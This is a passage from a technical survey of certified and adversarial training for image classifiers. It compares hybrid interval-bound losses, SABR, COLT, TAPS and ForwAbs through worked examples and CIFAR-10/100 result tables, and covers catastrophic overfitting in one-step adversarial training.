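MTL stands for multi-task learning, because the formula treats resistance to the attack and verifiability as two tasks. CC-IBP (CC for convex combination) averages the margins and then computes one loss from the result:

$$L_{\text{CC}} = L\big(-[(1-\alpha)\,m_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\underline{m}\,],\; y\big).$$

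Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the losses, which gives a weighted geometric mean:

$$L_{\text{Exp}} = L_{\text{adv}}^{\,1-\alpha}\; L_{\text{ver}}^{\,\alpha}.$$

The worked network with margin z = h₁ − h₂ + 3.5 shows how the formulas differ. Its true smallest margin is 1.5, and IBP's bound is −0.5. The loss at margin z is log(1 + e^(−z)). An attack that reaches x₂ = −1 finds the true smallest margin, so L_adv is 0.201, while IBP's bound gives an L_ver of 0.974. At α = 0.5, CC-IBP averages the two margins to 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.474.

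| Loss | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 0.201 | 0.279 | 0.588 | 0.897 | 0.974 |
| CC-IBP | 0.201 | 0.241 | 0.474 | 0.854 | 0.974 |
| Exp-IBP | 0.201 | 0.236 | 0.443 | 0.832 | 0.974 |

The MTL-IBP loss is at least as high as the CC-IBP loss because cross-entropy is convex, and at least as high as the Exp-IBP loss because a geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean with the same weights.

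The differences are modest here, but they become very large when IBP is loose. Suppose the margin under attack is 7 and IBP's bound is −100. With α = 0.01, the loss is about 1.0 under MTL-IBP, 0.0027 under CC-IBP and 0.0010 under Exp-IBP. MTL-IBP penalises the loose bound however large the margin under attack is, while under CC-IBP the large margin outweighs the bound. The coefficients De Palma and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 fit this pattern, with 0.004 for MTL-IBP, 0.01 for CC-IBP and 0.095 for Exp-IBP. At 8/255 they used 0.5 for all three.

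All three losses are what De Palma and colleagues call expressive. A family of losses L_α is expressive if it meets these conditions:

- L_adv ≤ L_α ≤ L_ver for every α between 0 and 1;
- L_α changes continuously with α and does not fall as α rises;
- L₀ = L_adv and L₁ = L_ver.

A single coefficient then covers the whole range from adversarial training to IBP training. The loss that Gowal and colleagues used is not expressive, because it mixes the IBP loss with the loss on the unaltered image, which can be lower than L_adv. De Palma and colleagues hypothesised that expressivity matters more than the particular formula. They expected the best α to depend on the verifier used on the trained network, since a stronger verifier can verify networks trained with less interval regularisation.

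### IBP on a small box

SABR, short for small adversarial bounding regions, came a year before these averages and mixes nothing explicitly. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, instead ran IBP on only part of the perturbation region. For each image, SABR proceeds as follows:

1. A PGD attack searches the whole region, of radius ε, for an input with high loss.
2. The algorithm places a smaller box of radius λε around that input, with λ between 0 and 1. If the box sticks out of the region, its centre moves inwards until the box fits.
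3. IBP propagates the small box through the network, and the training loss is the cross-entropy computed from the resulting bounds.

As λ approaches 0, the box shrinks to the input the attack found and the method becomes adversarial training, while at λ = 1 the box fills the region and the method is IBP training. Each box contains all the smaller ones, so IBP's lower bound on the margin never rises as λ grows. De Palma and colleagues used this to prove that SABR is expressive, with λ in the role of α.

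In the worked network, suppose the attack returns (0, −1) and λ is 0.5. The centre moves to (0, −0.5), and the box covers x₁ from −0.5 to 0.5 and x₂ from −1 to 0. IBP then bounds h₁ within [0.5, 2.5] and h₂ within [1.5, 3.5], so the margin is at least 0.5 − 3.5 + 3.5 = 0.5, and the loss is 0.474. CC-IBP gave the same loss at α = 0.5. In this network the two methods give the same margin, 1.5 − 2λ, at every value of the coefficient, because both ReLUs pass their inputs on unchanged and IBP's error grows in proportion to the size of the box.

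In most networks, shrinking the box reduces the error more than proportionally. For example, if a ReLU's input interval is centred on −1, its output is always 0 when the radius is 0.5, but can be anything from 0 to 1 when the radius is 2. Müller and colleagues proved that a ReLU's average output radius grows more than proportionally with its input radius if negative centres are more common than positive ones, as they tend to be in trained networks. Linear layers then multiply the radius, mostly by 10 to 100 per layer.

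A smaller box also aligns the robust loss more closely with the aim of classifying unaltered images. Müller and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 by measuring the cosine similarity between the gradients of the robust and clean losses. Cosine similarity is 1 when two gradients point the same way. It was 0.56 for the IBP loss in an IBP-trained network and 0.81 for SABR at λ = 0.05.

### Attacks on hidden states

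An attack can also search the network's hidden states. Balunovic and Vechev, in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, introduced this approach in 2020 under the name COLT (convex layerwise adversarial training). COLT trains the network in stages:

1. In the first stage, a PGD attack searches the input region and the optimiser trains the whole network.
2. COLT then freezes the first layer. For each image it computes a relaxation containing every state that this layer can produce from the perturbation region.
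3. The attack searches this relaxation for the hidden state that gives the highest loss, and the optimiser trains the remaining layers on it.
4. COLT freezes the next layer and repeats the process further along the network.

The relaxation is a zonotope, the shape that DeepZ produces. *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization* (2020), which adopts COLT's training scheme, writes the set at a hidden layer as

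$$\mathbb{C} = \{\,a + A e \;:\; e \in [-1, 1]^m \,\},$$

where a is the centre and the matrix A stretches and tilts a box. The attack can therefore search over e, whose entries each range from −1 to 1. In the worked network, the hidden states are (2, 2) + x₁(1, 1) + x₂(1, −1), which already has this form. An attack on that set finds a margin of 1.5 and nothing lower, because the set excludes the impossible state (0, 4) that spoils IBP's bound. When some ReLUs are unstable, the zonotope also contains states that no input can produce, and COLT trains the later layers to withstand those too.

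Training on such states does not tighten the relaxation. Fan and Li reported in *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) that when the relaxation is loose, an attack easily finds damaging hidden states, and these lie far from the relaxation's boundary. To tighten the relaxation, COLT adds a penalty for each ReLU in the next layer whose input range [l, u] includes zero. The penalty is proportional to −l·u, which is twice the area of the triangle relaxation, and is zero once the ReLU is stable. COLT also shifts the loss gradually from the old stage to the new one.

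COLT certified 60.5% of CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, a record at the time, but its stages make it slow and awkward to tune. Training a four-layer network took almost two days, and each stage needed its own penalty weight and training radius. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2022) removes the stages. Its method, IBP-R, attacks inputs over a region at least 1.6 times as wide as the target and applies the triangle penalty to every layer at once, using IBP to find l and u. It omits the penalty for any image on which the attack succeeds, since a verifier could not certify that image.

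The triangle penalty and the IBP loss address different weaknesses. In the worked network, both ReLUs are stable over the original region, so the penalty is zero even though IBP fails to certify the prediction. A verifier that uses linear relaxations finds the exact minimum over that region, so a network intended for such a verifier needs no further change. IBP-R is not expressive, because no setting of its penalty turns it into IBP training.

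In *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, Mao, Müller and colleagues kept COLT's attack on hidden states but trained all the layers together. Their method, TAPS, splits the network into two parts. IBP carries the input region through the first part to produce a box of hidden states, and PGD searches this box for states on which the second part has a high loss. IBP overestimates the effect of the attack in the first part and PGD may underestimate it in the second, so the two errors partly cancel.

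TAPS runs a separate attack for each incorrect class and computes the cross-entropy from the worst margins found. A single attack on the overall loss can find a state that the network classifies correctly, even when the network misclassifies others in the box. When Mao and colleagues used a single attack with one ReLU layer in the second part of the network, training on MNIST collapsed and clean accuracy ended at 31.47%, compared with 97.94% with separate attacks.

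The main technical difficulty is getting a gradient back to the first part of the network. The optimiser must know how the attack's hidden state would move if the limits of the box moved, but the search defines no such derivative. TAPS supplies one by a rule. For a coordinate ẑ in the interval [l, u], the derivative with respect to the lower limit is

$$\frac{\partial \hat z}{\partial l} = \max\!\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{\hat z - l}{0.5\,(u-l)}\Big),$$

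with a mirror-image rule for the upper limit. A coordinate at the lower limit moves fully with it, a coordinate a quarter of the way up moves half as much, and one at or above the midpoint ignores it. COLT has no such link, so its frozen layers receive no gradient. Mao and colleagues conclude that COLT never trains its early layers for tight bounds. This is slightly too strong, because COLT's penalty does act on each layer before freezing it.

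Where we split the network determines how much TAPS differs from IBP. If we split the example network after its ReLUs, the second part is only a weighted sum. The attack then finds the corner (0, 4), and the margin is −0.5, the same as under IBP. The attack can improve on interval bounds only if the second part contains ReLUs. STAPS, a variant of TAPS, starts from SABR's small box instead of the full region, which reduces the regularisation of early layers as well as late ones.

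### Why a low hybrid loss is not a proof

Hybrid losses lack the soundness of the IBP loss, so they can fall below the true worst-case loss. An expressive loss and the worst-case loss both lie between L_adv and L_ver, but the definition of an expressive loss doesn't determine whether it is above or below the worst-case loss.

The outcome depends on the attack. If the attack finds the true worst case, L_adv equals the worst-case loss and every expressive loss is at least as high. But suppose that a weak attack on the worked network stalls at the unaltered input, where the margin is 3.5 and the loss 0.030. At α = 0.1, MTL-IBP gives

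$$0.9 \times 0.030 + 0.1 \times 0.974 = 0.124,$$

which is below the true worst-case loss of 0.201. CC-IBP gives 0.044 and Exp-IBP 0.042. Confirming that an attack has found the true worst case is as hard as verifying the network, so the training loss cannot rule out this situation.

The network in this example is robust, but if we reduce the constant in its margin from 3.5 to 1.5, the margin at x₂ = −1 becomes −0.5 and the network misclassifies that input. With the same stalled attack, L_adv is 0.201, L_ver is 2.579 and MTL-IBP at α = 0.1 gives 0.439. The loss at a margin of zero is 0.693, so treating 0.439 as an upper bound on the worst-case loss would lead to the wrong conclusion that no input in the region changes the prediction.

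Some common adjustments move these losses even further from a bound. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, SABR multiplies IBP's limits by 0.8 before each ReLU, which discards some values the unit might take. De Palma and colleagues ran the attack over a radius of 4.2/255 while computing IBP's bounds at 2/255. An attack outside the target region may find a loss above the worst-case loss inside it, so L_adv is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound and the definition of expressivity no longer strictly applies. Both adjustments give the attack more influence relative to the bound.

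### Verifying the network after training

An unsound training loss can waste training time, but it cannot produce a false certificate, because a proof of robustness depends only on the finished network's parameters. After training, the verifier computes sound bounds over the full perturbation region without using the attack, the coefficient or the small boxes. If the training loss was misleading, the verifier runs out of time or finds a counterexample, and certified accuracy falls. In the altered example network, branch and bound would find the misclassified input at x₂ = −1.

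De Palma and colleagues checked the same CIFAR-10 networks with verifiers of increasing strength. The middle column gives the share certified by the better of CROWN and IBP.

| Training, radius | IBP | CROWN or IBP | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP, 2/255 | 0.00% | 52.37% | 63.78% |
| MTL-IBP, 2/255 | 0.00% | 51.35% | 63.24% |
| Exp-IBP, 2/255 | 0.00% | 47.87% | 61.65% |
| CC-IBP, 8/255 | 34.02% | 34.02% | 35.27% |
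| MTL-IBP, 8/255 | 34.64% | 34.64% | 35.44% |
| Exp-IBP, 8/255 | 33.88% | 33.88% | 35.04% |

At the smaller radius, IBP certifies no test images, although its bounds were part of the training loss, while branch and bound certifies more than three fifths of them. The weight on IBP's bounds was too small to make those bounds useful on the trained network, but large enough to let a better verifier prove robustness on many images. At 8/255, where the weight was 0.5, the share of images that IBP alone certifies is within about one percentage point of the share that branch and bound certifies.

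Training with a weak bound can make a network easier to verify, partly by reducing the number of unstable ReLUs, which branch and bound has to split. Müller and colleagues counted these on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, using interval bounds over the whole perturbation region. On average, 65.5% of ReLUs were unstable in the adversarially trained network, 3.67% in the SABR network and 1.18% in the IBP network. SABR also left 35.9% of ReLUs active on a typical image, close to the 36.5% under adversarial training and well above the 26.2% under IBP training.

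The best amount of regularisation therefore depends on the verifier. Müller and colleagues trained networks with λ from 0.0125 to 1 and checked them with several verifiers. At λ = 1 the choice of verifier made little difference. As λ fell, the share of inputs certified by interval bounds dropped quickly. The share certified by a complete verifier first rose, because the networks became more accurate, and then fell once regularisation was too weak. Without recent complete verifiers, small boxes would have appeared only to reduce the share certified.

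### Whether expressivity matters

De Palma and colleagues tested their hypothesis mainly by comparing expressive losses that have little else in common. If the formula were decisive, a crude average of two losses should do worse than SABR's chosen boxes. The results were close when the losses were tuned similarly, with each coefficient chosen on held-out training images. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy on the test set was 63.70% for CC-IBP and 63.33% for both MTL-IBP and SABR. Clean accuracy was between 79.26% and 79.95%.

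Much of the apparent advantage of the new losses on Tiny ImageNet came from tuning. At radius 1/255, SABR had originally certified 20.46% of images with a clean accuracy of 28.85%. De Palma and colleagues reduced its λ from 0.4 to 0.01 and strengthened a penalty on weight size. With these changes, SABR certified 25.85% with a clean accuracy of 38.68%, close to CC-IBP's 26.39% and 38.61%. The researchers tuned directly on the evaluation images, as earlier work had done, so these figures are somewhat optimistic for both methods.

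IBP-R is not expressive, so its results are better evidence on whether a loss must be expressive to do well than the close results among expressive losses. At 2/255, a double-width network trained with IBP-R had a clean accuracy of 80.46% and a certified accuracy of 62.03%, almost the same as the 80.61% and 61.65% of Exp-IBP on a standard-width network. But at 8/255, IBP-R's best certified accuracy was 27.55%, against 35.04% for Exp-IBP. Expressivity seems to matter most where training needs strong interval regularisation, which IBP-R cannot supply.

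An expressive formula does not guarantee good results either. Fan and Li had already used the MTL-IBP formula with α = 0.5 as a baseline in a layer-by-layer scheme like COLT's. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP certified 26.22% of images on their network, compared with about 34.6% for De Palma and colleagues at the same α. De Palma and colleagues attributed the difference to Fan and Li's staged training and to their own newer initialisation and regularisation.

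They also tested whether the lower end of the range has to come from an attack. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they replaced the attack's input with the unaltered image in CC-IBP and raised α to compensate. Certified accuracy fell from 63.78% to 38.80%. At 8/255 it fell only from 35.27% to 33.21%, presumably because the interval bound already dominated the loss.

But the attack doesn't have to be strong. Replacing eight PGD steps with a single FGSM step reduced CC-IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 by less than a point, to 62.94%, and made no meaningful difference at 8/255. One-step attacks can cause catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of resistance to multi-step attacks. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, describe this as an obstacle to using one-step attacks at large radii. The earlier experiments with CC-IBP and MTL-IBP showed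 no sign of it, and De Palma and colleagues suspected that the IBP term prevented it.

### Whether a closer approximation helps

SABR and TAPS rest on the idea that a training loss works better the more closely it approximates the true worst-case loss. Mao and colleagues measured the approximation error on an MNIST network small enough for an exact solver to compute the true worst-case loss. TAPS had the smallest average error and the least variation, ahead of SABR, IBP and PGD. When they compared IBP, SABR and TAPS on a small network, the methods with more precise approximations also had higher certified accuracy, but this is weak evidence for a general rule because the three methods differ in other ways too.

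In their work on expressive losses, De Palma and colleagues tested the idea by varying the coefficient within each method. They trained on 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images with five coefficients per radius and kept the rest for validation. Computing the exact worst-case loss was infeasible for these networks, so they ran branch and bound for 15 seconds on each margin and used the resulting upper bound instead. They compared two ways of choosing the coefficient. One minimised the sum of the clean loss and the branch-and-bound loss. The other picked the coefficient whose training loss was closest, on average, to the branch-and-bound loss. They then retrained on all the training images and obtained the following test results, with clean accuracy listed before certified accuracy.

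| Loss, radius | Lowest summed loss | Closest approximation |
|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP, 2/255 | 79.95% / 63.70% | 81.93% / 61.12% |
| MTL-IBP, 2/255 | 79.26% / 63.33% | 79.86% / 62.43% |
| SABR, 2/255 | 79.69% / 63.33% | 81.48% / 60.01% |
| CC-IBP, 8/255 | 53.62% / 35.11% | 51.45% / 35.29% |
| MTL-IBP, 8/255 | 57.15% / 33.84% | 57.15% / 33.84% |
| SABR, 8/255 | 57.23% / 33.47% | 51.95% / 35.01% |

In all five cases where the choices differed, the network with the lowest summed loss had the higher sum of clean and certified accuracy, by 0.3 to 3.7 points. This supports De Palma and colleagues' conclusion that a closer approximation does not necessarily give a better trade-off, but it does not show that precision is useless. In each case, one network has better clean accuracy and the other has better certified accuracy, so the ranking depends on giving the two equal weight. Adding the accuracies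 also suits a rule that minimises the sum of the corresponding losses.

At 2/255, the coefficients with the lowest summed loss gave training losses above the branch-and-bound loss, and therefore above the true worst-case loss. At 8/255, they gave training losses below the branch-and-bound loss. But the branch-and-bound loss at 8/255 may be well above the true worst-case loss, so this result doesn't show that the training losses underestimated the worst case.

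The best training loss might overshoot because the worst-case loss measures whether a network is robust, not how hard that is to prove. In the worked network, the contributions of x₁ through h₁ and h₂ cancel, so removing them would not lower the true worst-case loss. It would lower the IBP term and make the network easier to verify.

Results for TAPS show the same thing at a larger scale. Mao and colleagues normally multiply the TAPS loss by the IBP loss, so that an image contributes little if either one is small. On MNIST at radius 0.3, this gave 94.01% accuracy under attack and 93.62% certified accuracy, and the verifier took 6.9 seconds per image on average. When they trained on the TAPS loss alone, the network resisted attacks about as well but was much harder to verify, with 94.5% accuracy under attack, 17.5% certified accuracy and an average time of 817 seconds. They could check only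 part of the test set for this network within a two-day limit, but the gap in certified accuracy is far too large for the choice of images to explain.

Kaulen and colleagues have since qualified the claim that all expressive losses are much alike. They tuned each method more systematically, using an automatic search over its settings, and compared the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy it could reach. SABR generally did better where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy was high. They also found that the trade-off depends on interactions among several settings, so adjusting α alone does not reach all the best combinations. Newer methods keep the hybrid structure but add distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. De Palma adds it to CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR, while *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* replaces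 the plain attack loss with a distillation loss and keeps the IBP loss.

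## Effects on resistance to attacks

Many people who train robust classifiers care about accuracy under attack and never intend to verify the network, so a bound is useful to them only if it makes the network harder to attack. In the MNIST comparison, the network trained on interval bounds was about five percentage points less accurate under PGD than the one trained on PGD examples. But bounds have an advantage when the training attack is weak. Training can lower the loss under a weak attack by making the worst input hard to find, which doesn't lower a loss computed from a sound bound.

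Weak attacks are attractive because they are faster than strong ones. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training with ten-step PGD takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. Training with FGSM, which uses a single step, takes only twice as much as ordinary training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on one-step attacks can fail abruptly. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at radius 8/255 and tested it with ten-step PGD after every pass through the data. Accuracy under PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single pass, while the network still resisted FGSM. This failure, called catastrophic overfitting, is not visible in the training loss.

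A network with one input shows how this can happen. Let the attacker set x anywhere from −1 to 1, let the unaltered input be x = 0, and let the margin be

$$5 - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) + 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5).$$

At x = 0 the margin is 1 and falls as x rises, so FGSM jumps to x = 1, where the margin is 1 again. At x = 0.5 the margin is −1 and the network misclassifies the input. PGD with steps of 0.25 would reach this point. Training on the FGSM example gives a loss of 0.31, while the worst-case loss is 1.31.

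FGSM misses the dip because the loss is not locally linear, meaning it does not change at a nearly constant rate across the perturbation region. The gradient at the starting point leads to the worst corner if the loss is locally linear, but it is a poor guide to the rest of the region if the loss bends.

Pan observed the bending directly by repeating the training and saving the weights every 100 batches. Between the last healthy set of weights and the first damaged one, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to zero. Short multi-step attacks were also misleading, since accuracy under three small PGD steps rose to 86% as accuracy under ten steps fell.

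The cause of the collapse is still disputed. Pan compared the weights with their running average, which kept its resistance to PGD throughout the collapse. Along a straight line from the average to the damaged weights, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, but accuracy under PGD fell by 69–77% of its value. In Pan's explanation, the weights drift in a direction that hardly affects the training loss, so gradient descent doesn't push them back. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) relates the collapse to backdoor attacks, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links it to the network forgetting features that several classes share. More than one of these explanations could be right, since they describe different aspects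 of the collapse.

### N-FGSM, GradAlign and ELLE

The simplest remedies add random noise. Wong, Rice and Kolter found in 2020 that FGSM could avoid the collapse at moderate radii if it started from a random point in the region and took a slightly longer step. N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses more noise:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \eta + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big).$$

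Each entry of the noise η is usually uniform between −2ε and 2ε, and the algorithm does not move the resulting input back into the perturbation region. In the one-input example, a quarter of the possible noise values lead N-FGSM to a misclassified input, and training on that input would lift the dip. The noise adds almost no computation, but N-FGSM also suffers catastrophic overfitting at large radii.

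GradAlign and ELLE penalise the loss of local linearity itself. GradAlign, from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, compares the gradient at the unaltered input with the gradient at a random point in the region, and adds the penalty

$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big).$$

The penalty is 0 if the gradients point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions. In the example, they are opposed whenever the random point lies above 0.5, so the average penalty is 0.5. Training on this penalty is slow because it requires differentiating a gradient.

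ELLE needs only the values of the loss. It draws two random points a and b from the region and a third point c on the line between them, with c = (1 − t)a + tb. It then penalises

$$\big[L(c) - (1-t)\,L(a) - t\,L(b)\big]^2,$$

which is zero if the loss is linear along that line. In the example, with a = 0, b = 1 and t = 0.5, the loss is 1.31 at the midpoint and 0.31 at both ends, so the penalty is 1.

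Pan's comparison of fast methods indicates how well these remedies work at the usual radius of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy under AutoAttack was 37.3% for FGSM, 47.8% for N-FGSM and 48.0% for GradAlign. FGSM does this well only because the benchmark keeps the weights that performed best against PGD on held-out images, which in practice are weights from before the collapse. ELLE averaged 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25 points, so at least one of its runs must have failed badly.

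### Why bounds might prevent the collapse

The most direct study of whether bounds can help is *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* by De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024). They hypothesised that the hybrid losses designed for certified training could make one-step adversarial training more resistant to strong attacks if the coefficient was tuned for that purpose rather than for certified accuracy, as in earlier work.

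De Palma and colleagues reasoned that training with multi-step attacks makes networks more locally linear, and that such networks should have tighter bounds. Measurements on CNN-7 fit this. At radius 24/255 on CIFAR-10, the average IBP loss was about 3.3 million after training with N-FGSM, 213,000 after five-step PGD and 26,000 after ten-step PGD. This is only a correlation, so they then reduced the IBP loss deliberately.

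The one-input example shows how that could work. The first ReLU's output ranges from 0 to 2 and the second's from 0 to 0.5, so IBP's lower bound on the margin is 5 − 8 + 0 = −3. The corresponding loss is 3.05, whereas FGSM finds a loss of only 0.31. Gradient descent can raise the bound by shrinking the weight of 4 on the first ReLU. Halving this weight raises the bound to 1 and the true minimum to 2, which removes the misclassified inputs. Pan's account of the collapse would also explain such an effect, because a penalty on wide bounds could supply a gradient where the ordinary training loss is nearly flat. Pan did not measure bounds, so this link is untested.

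### ForwAbs

Computing an IBP bound takes about as much compute as two forward passes. This is a small addition to ten-step PGD but a large one to a one-step attack, so De Palma and colleagues designed ForwAbs (short for "forward pass in absolute value"), a penalty that requires less compute.

The derivation starts from the widths of IBP's intervals. Let δᵏ be the vector of widths after the k-th affine layer, before any ReLU. The perturbation region has width 2ε in every coordinate, so

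$$\delta^1 = 2\varepsilon\,|W^1|\,\mathbf{1},$$

where **1** is a vector of ones. At each later layer, IBP first applies the ReLU to both ends of the interval and then multiplies the new width by the absolute weights:

$$\delta^k = |W^k|\,\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(u^{k-1}) - \mathrm{ReLU}(l^{k-1})\big).$$

A ReLU never widens an interval. It leaves the width unchanged if both ends are positive, reduces it to zero if both are negative, and cuts off the negative part otherwise. The bracket is therefore at most u^(k−1) − l^(k−1), which is δ^(k−1). Ignoring the ReLUs at every layer gives an upper bound on the final width:

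$$\delta^n \;\le\; \bar\delta^{\,n} = 2\varepsilon\,|W^n|\cdots|W^1|\,\mathbf{1}.$$

ForwAbs adds the entries of this vector to the loss under attack, with a coefficient λ:

$$L_{\text{ForwAbs}} = L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}^{\top}\bar\delta^{\,n}.$$

A single forward pass computes the penalty, using the absolute values of the weights and leaving out the biases and ReLUs.

In the worked network with margin z = h₁ − h₂ + 3.5, the first layer's weights are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and ε is 1. ForwAbs therefore gives each hidden unit a width of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. The last layer's weights are 1 and −1, so the final width is 4 + 4 = 8. IBP's interval for the margin, [−0.5, 7.5], has the same width because both ReLUs pass their inputs on unchanged. The true range has width 4, so ForwAbs, like IBP, penalises variation that cancels out in the margin.

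ForwAbs overestimates IBP's width when a ReLU cuts off part of an interval. In the one-input example, the second ReLU receives values between −1.5 and 0.5 and returns values between 0 and 0.5. IBP uses the returned width of 0.5, for a total of 4 × 2 + 8 × 0.5 = 12. ForwAbs uses the incoming width of 2, for a total of 24. The overestimate can grow from layer to layer, but the penalty only has to push the weights in a useful direction.

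On PreActResNet18, ForwAbs reduced the IBP loss to roughly the level that MTL-IBP reached, with much less computation. A strong penalty on the sum of the absolute weights did not lower the loss that far, so the effect does not come simply from making weights small.

### Tests with one-step attacks

De Palma and colleagues first tried adding bounds to plain FGSM. They trained PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 passes through the data, a common set-up in work on one-step attacks. Without bounds, accuracy under PGD collapsed about halfway through training at radius 8/255, and by the third pass at 24/255. Adding MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP or ForwAbs prevented the collapse at both radii. For each method, they reported results for the smallest coefficient that worked among those they tried. Because they chose it on the test images, the experiment shows that bounds can prevent the collapse but does not give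 a fair estimate of the resulting accuracy. The three methods also worked when a smooth activation function replaced the ReLU.

In a related experiment, De Palma and colleagues tested whether the IBP term had prevented catastrophic overfitting in the earlier work on expressive losses, which mostly used a weak one-step attack. They trained CNN-7 with that attack alone, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0% on both MNIST at radius 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The best published networks trained with expressive losses reached 94.02% and 36.50%, so the IBP term had prevented catastrophic overfitting.

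At CIFAR-10's smaller radius of 2/255, training with the attack alone did not collapse, so the bound had no collapse to prevent. It reached 74.46% accuracy under attack, compared with 69.33% for the best expressive loss. The networks trained with expressive losses had been tuned for certified accuracy, so this gap may overstate how much accuracy under attack must be lost by using a bound.

The more realistic test used N-FGSM at large radii. De Palma and colleagues held out a fifth of the training images and chose the coefficients that gave the highest AutoAttack accuracy on those images at 24/255. They then trained on the full training set, using the same coefficients at smaller radii. The table gives the CIFAR-10 test accuracy under AutoAttack at 24/255 for three networks, averaged over five runs. PGD-5 and PGD-10 are adversarial training with five and ten PGD steps, and CNN-5 is a five-layer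 version of CNN-7.

| Network | ForwAbs | Exp-IBP | PGD-5 | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet18 | 12.92% | 13.67% | 12.39% | 15.83% |
| CNN-7 | 14.98% | 14.50% | 13.29% | 16.03% |
| CNN-5 | 14.36% | 15.26% | 12.94% | 15.28% |

On all three networks, a one-step attack with either penalty, Exp-IBP or ForwAbs, did better than PGD-5. Exp-IBP matched PGD-10 on the shallowest network. Exp-IBP took slightly less time per pass than PGD-5, which took about half as long as PGD-10. ForwAbs took little longer than N-FGSM alone.

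On CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet18, the certified training methods matched or outperformed an adaptive version of ELLE, a penalty designed for this purpose, at radii of 20/255 and above. ForwAbs was at least competitive at every radius tested and needed less computation. However, ELLE usually preserved more clean accuracy, and it was clearly better under attack on CIFAR-100.

### Longer training at large radii

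Interval training usually needs a long schedule, so De Palma and colleagues also trained CNN-7 for 160 passes, raising the radius gradually during the first half. They tuned the coefficients of Exp-IBP and ForwAbs separately for each setting, except for CIFAR-10 at 16/255, where they reused the values from 24/255. They also included pure IBP training in the comparison. Each cell lists clean accuracy first, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

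| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 77.28% / 37.76% | 62.38% / 7.13% | 57.46% / 0.23% | 29.07% / 0.02% |
| PGD-5 | 79.81% / 37.32% | 64.07% / 18.19% | 49.31% / 11.47% | 28.53% / 5.52% |
| PGD-10 | 77.07% / 40.14% | 58.44% / 21.13% | 39.99% / 15.14% | 23.56% / 6.15% |
| ForwAbs | 74.26% / 37.92% | 46.54% / 17.61% | 30.15% / 14.39% | 16.85% / 4.31% |
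| Exp-IBP | 76.30% / 38.44% | 31.30% / 20.72% | 23.03% / 14.79% | 6.85% / 3.25% |
| Pure IBP | 39.37% / 29.43% | 31.65% / 21.72% | 23.51% / 16.73% | 7.29% / 3.78% |

On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 8/255, networks trained with PGD-10 resist attacks best, and those trained with pure IBP do much worse. Exp-IBP, with a coefficient of only 0.005, does slightly better than N-FGSM and PGD-5. The Exp-IBP network has an IBP loss of about 49,000, and IBP certifies it on none of the test images. A small amount of interval regularisation can therefore help a little against attacks without making the network verifiable by IBP.

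Pure IBP overtakes PGD-10 at the larger radii. Its lead at 16/255 is small compared with the variation in the results, but the 1.6-point lead at 24/255 is clearer. Exp-IBP also improved at 24/255 when it used PGD-5 instead of N-FGSM, reaching 16.45% accuracy under AutoAttack.

A stronger attack could not reverse this ranking. IBP certifies the IBP-trained networks as robust on 21.62% of CIFAR-10 test images at 16/255 and 16.56% at 24/255, which is almost every image on which they withstand AutoAttack. Their true robust accuracy is at least this high, while AutoAttack shows that the true robust accuracy of the PGD-10 networks is at most 21.13% and 15.14%. At these radii, the IBP-trained networks are therefore both easier to verify and more resistant to attacks.

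The result is modest in absolute terms, though. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a network that always gives the same answer is 10% accurate under every attack. At 24/255, pure IBP is 16.73% accurate under attack and only 23.51% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 39.99% on unaltered images for PGD-10. The IBP-trained network has an average IBP loss of 2.22, while a network that gave every class the same score would have a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30. It is thus not far from treating all images alike, and few applications would accept such low accuracy on unaltered images for an extra 1.6 points under attack.

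On CIFAR-100, by contrast, both PGD methods do better under attack than every method that uses bounds. PGD-10 reaches 6.15%, well above pure IBP's 3.78%. Adding bounds still prevents N-FGSM's complete collapse, but five-step PGD also avoids collapse and keeps far more clean accuracy.

### Where bounds do not help

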